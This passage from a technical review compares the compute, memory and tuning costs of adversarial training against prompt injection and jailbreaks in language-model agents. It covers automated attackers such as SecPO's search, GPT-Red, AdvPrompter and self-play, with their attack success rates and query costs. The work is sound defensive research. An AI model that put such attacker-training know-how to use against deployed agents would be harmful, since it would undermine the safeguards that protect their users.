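The GPU-hours also leave out the attacker and judge, which ran as commercial services. The search made 240 attempts per example, or about 4.6 million in all. Each attempt required a response from the model, a score from the judge and, after the first eight for each example, a rewrite from the attacker. With the final checks, this comes to about 9.2 million queries to outside services.

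Chen and colleagues do not report what their training search cost, but the cost of running a test they released allows a rough estimate. Running up to 800 attempts on each of 80 agent tasks costs less than $200, or about 0.3 cents per attempt. At that price, the training search would have cost up to $14,000. The real figure could be quite different because the test uses other models and longer tasks.

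Saving the attacks spreads the compute used to find them over later models. Training Qwen on the attacks found against Llama took 7 hours on eight H200s. This is also a form of amortisation, but it reuses a set of texts instead of a trained network, and the texts cannot adapt to weaknesses that only Qwen has.

### Joint training outside the largest companies

Joint training outside the leading AI companies seems more feasible than Chen and colleagues suggest, at least for short conversations. Liu and colleagues, at the University of Washington and Stanford, used self-play to train five models of 3 to 14 billion parameters, updating every parameter. They say self-play can replace standard safety training without significant extra computation, because one network plays both attacker and defender.

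Self-play can also need far fewer model calls per example. A round takes one attack, one reply and one judgement, whereas SecPO's search makes up to 240 of each. SecPO's run makes enough calls for about 4.6 million rounds of self-play. But self-play also has to update the attacker, which may need many rounds before it finds anything useful, so the full run may not take less compute.

Chen and colleagues trained their own attackers by reinforcement learning to test their models. Each PISmith attacker had 4 billion parameters and trained on 100 examples, with 15 attempts per example on each of ten passes. That is 15,000 attempts, far fewer than the 4.6 million in the search. The model under attack stayed fixed, but a university group could evidently do this kind of training several times.

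Chen and colleagues cite two prompt injection defences, ARLAS and CoER, that also use joint training, with attackers trained by reinforcement learning. They say ARLAS improved robustness by only about 1%, even against a static attack. Getting joint training to work may be a bigger obstacle than its cost.

Training against prompt injection in agents takes more compute than training against single-message jailbreaks, because each attempt can involve a long series of tool calls. GPT-Red's training also took more compute because it used many defenders and discarded the attacker's trial runs instead of training the defenders on them.

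Wallace and colleagues report GPT-Red's training compute only relative to OpenAI's other training, so it cannot be converted into GPU-hours or compared directly with SecPO's. They started from GPT-5.5 instead of an untrained network, and used some of the compute for ordinary tasks to preserve abilities such as following instructions. OpenAI could use the resulting attacker both to train GPT-5.6 and to test it. A smaller developer that only wants to defend one model would have less reason to train such an attacker.

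### Memory and low-rank training

A method may need more memory than is available even if it would run fast enough. Training a network commonly means storing a gradient and two running averages for every parameter, in addition to the parameter itself. For a model with 8 billion parameters, that is 24 billion extra numbers, and a separate attacker of the same size doubles the total. Self-RedTeam avoids this by using one network as both attacker and defender. Its reinforcement learning method also does not need the extra network that some methods use to predict rewards. Xu and colleagues need memory for three networks: the generator, a frozen classifier and the classifier they are training.

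Low-rank adaptation (LoRA) makes training cheaper by freezing the original weights. For each chosen weight matrix W, it trains only a small correction:

$$W'=W+BA,\qquad B\in\mathbb{R}^{d\times r},\quad A\in\mathbb{R}^{r\times d}$$

Here A and B are matrices and r is much smaller than d. A full matrix with d = 4,096 has about 16.8 million numbers. SecPO uses r = 64, which gives the correction about 524,000 numbers, or 3.1% as many as the full matrix. AdvPrompter uses r = 8, which gives it about 66,000, or 0.4%.

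AdvPrompter's attacker starts as a copy of the language model that scores how natural each suffix is. The two can share the same frozen weights, so the attacker needs extra memory only for its corrections to those weights.

LoRA does much less to reduce the compute needed to find attacks, because every attempt in SecPO's search still runs the whole model, however few parameters training updates. So LoRA helps most when memory is the limit and least when the search takes most of the time.

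Avoiding gradients also saves memory. A backward pass normally needs the intermediate results of the forward pass, which take up a lot of memory in a large model. AdvPrompter's search uses only the chatbot's output probabilities, so it can discard the intermediate results. SecPO's training needs gradients, but it saves memory by recomputing some intermediate results when needed, which takes extra time.

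### Tuning and failed runs

Published running times usually cover only the final, successful run. If a run takes time T and produces a usable model with probability p, and failures become clear only at the end, the expected time to get a usable model is T/p. Training with Jiang and colleagues' one-gradient attacker took 47% as long as training with the ten-step gradient attack. If the gradient attack always worked, the learned attacker would be slower overall once fewer than 47% of its runs succeeded. For MAG on the small translation dataset, the threshold would be about 42%.

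Learned attackers seem prone to such failures. Early on, GPT-Red collapsed more than once onto a narrow class of attacks, and the first attempt to train AdvPrompter with reinforcement learning failed. Jiang and colleagues also tried a faster attacker network that processed smaller versions of the images, but training became less stable.

Even a completed run may produce a weak attacker. After standard training, AdvPrompter succeeded against Llama2-7b on only 17.6% of its training requests, with ten attempts each. Paulus and colleagues raised this to 48.4% by first training the attacker on suffixes found against another chatbot, which required more computation. Against Mistral-7b, AdvPrompter succeeded on 97.1% of requests with standard training alone.

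Gradient methods need tuning too, and Chen and colleagues also used computation on trials of a continuous attack that they abandoned. They say that adaptive tests required too many resources for them to check systematically how SecPO's settings affect its results. Counting the failed runs of only one method would understate the computation the other needs.

### Comparing methods at equal cost

A robustness gain may come from extra computation instead of a better attack. To rule this out, researchers can give each method the same amount of computation, counting any separate training of the attacker. For Jiang and colleagues' image experiments, they would compare the one-gradient attacker with a four-step gradient attack and the two-gradient attacker with a six-step one. Both baselines would use less computation than the ten-step attack and might produce less robust models. Alternatively, the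 learned attackers could train until they had used as much time as the ten-step attack.

Youbi Idrissi and Clinchant's double-batch control, which accounted for MAG's gain on clean text but not for its robustness, is a step in this direction. It makes as many updates as the ordinary baseline but with batches twice as large, so its training time is probably closer to MAG's than the baseline's is. They did not report how long this control took, and they ran no similar control for doubly adversarial training, which takes more than twice as long as MAG.

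Tests of robustness also need a stated budget. Wallace and colleagues compared GPT-Red with GPT-5.5 on ten data-theft tasks, plotting each attacker's successful attacks against the tokens it had used. GPT-5.5 matched GPT-Red on the easier tasks but then stopped making progress, while GPT-Red went on to solve harder ones. This is a fair comparison of the finished attackers, but it does not show whether training GPT-Red was a better use of computation than running GPT-5.5 for much longer.

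Chen and colleagues instead report the queries and money an attacker needs. Successful Genetic attacks on agent tasks took an average of 109 queries and $5.92 against Qwen trained with Meta-SecAlign, and 227 queries and $34.90 against Qwen trained with SecPO. The average number of queries roughly doubled, but these averages exclude failed cases. The attacks succeeded in 63 of 80 cases against Meta-SecAlign and 7 of 80 against SecPO. If every failed case used all 800 attempts, the attacker needed about 325 queries per success against Meta-SecAlign and about 8,600 against SecPO, or about 26 times as many.
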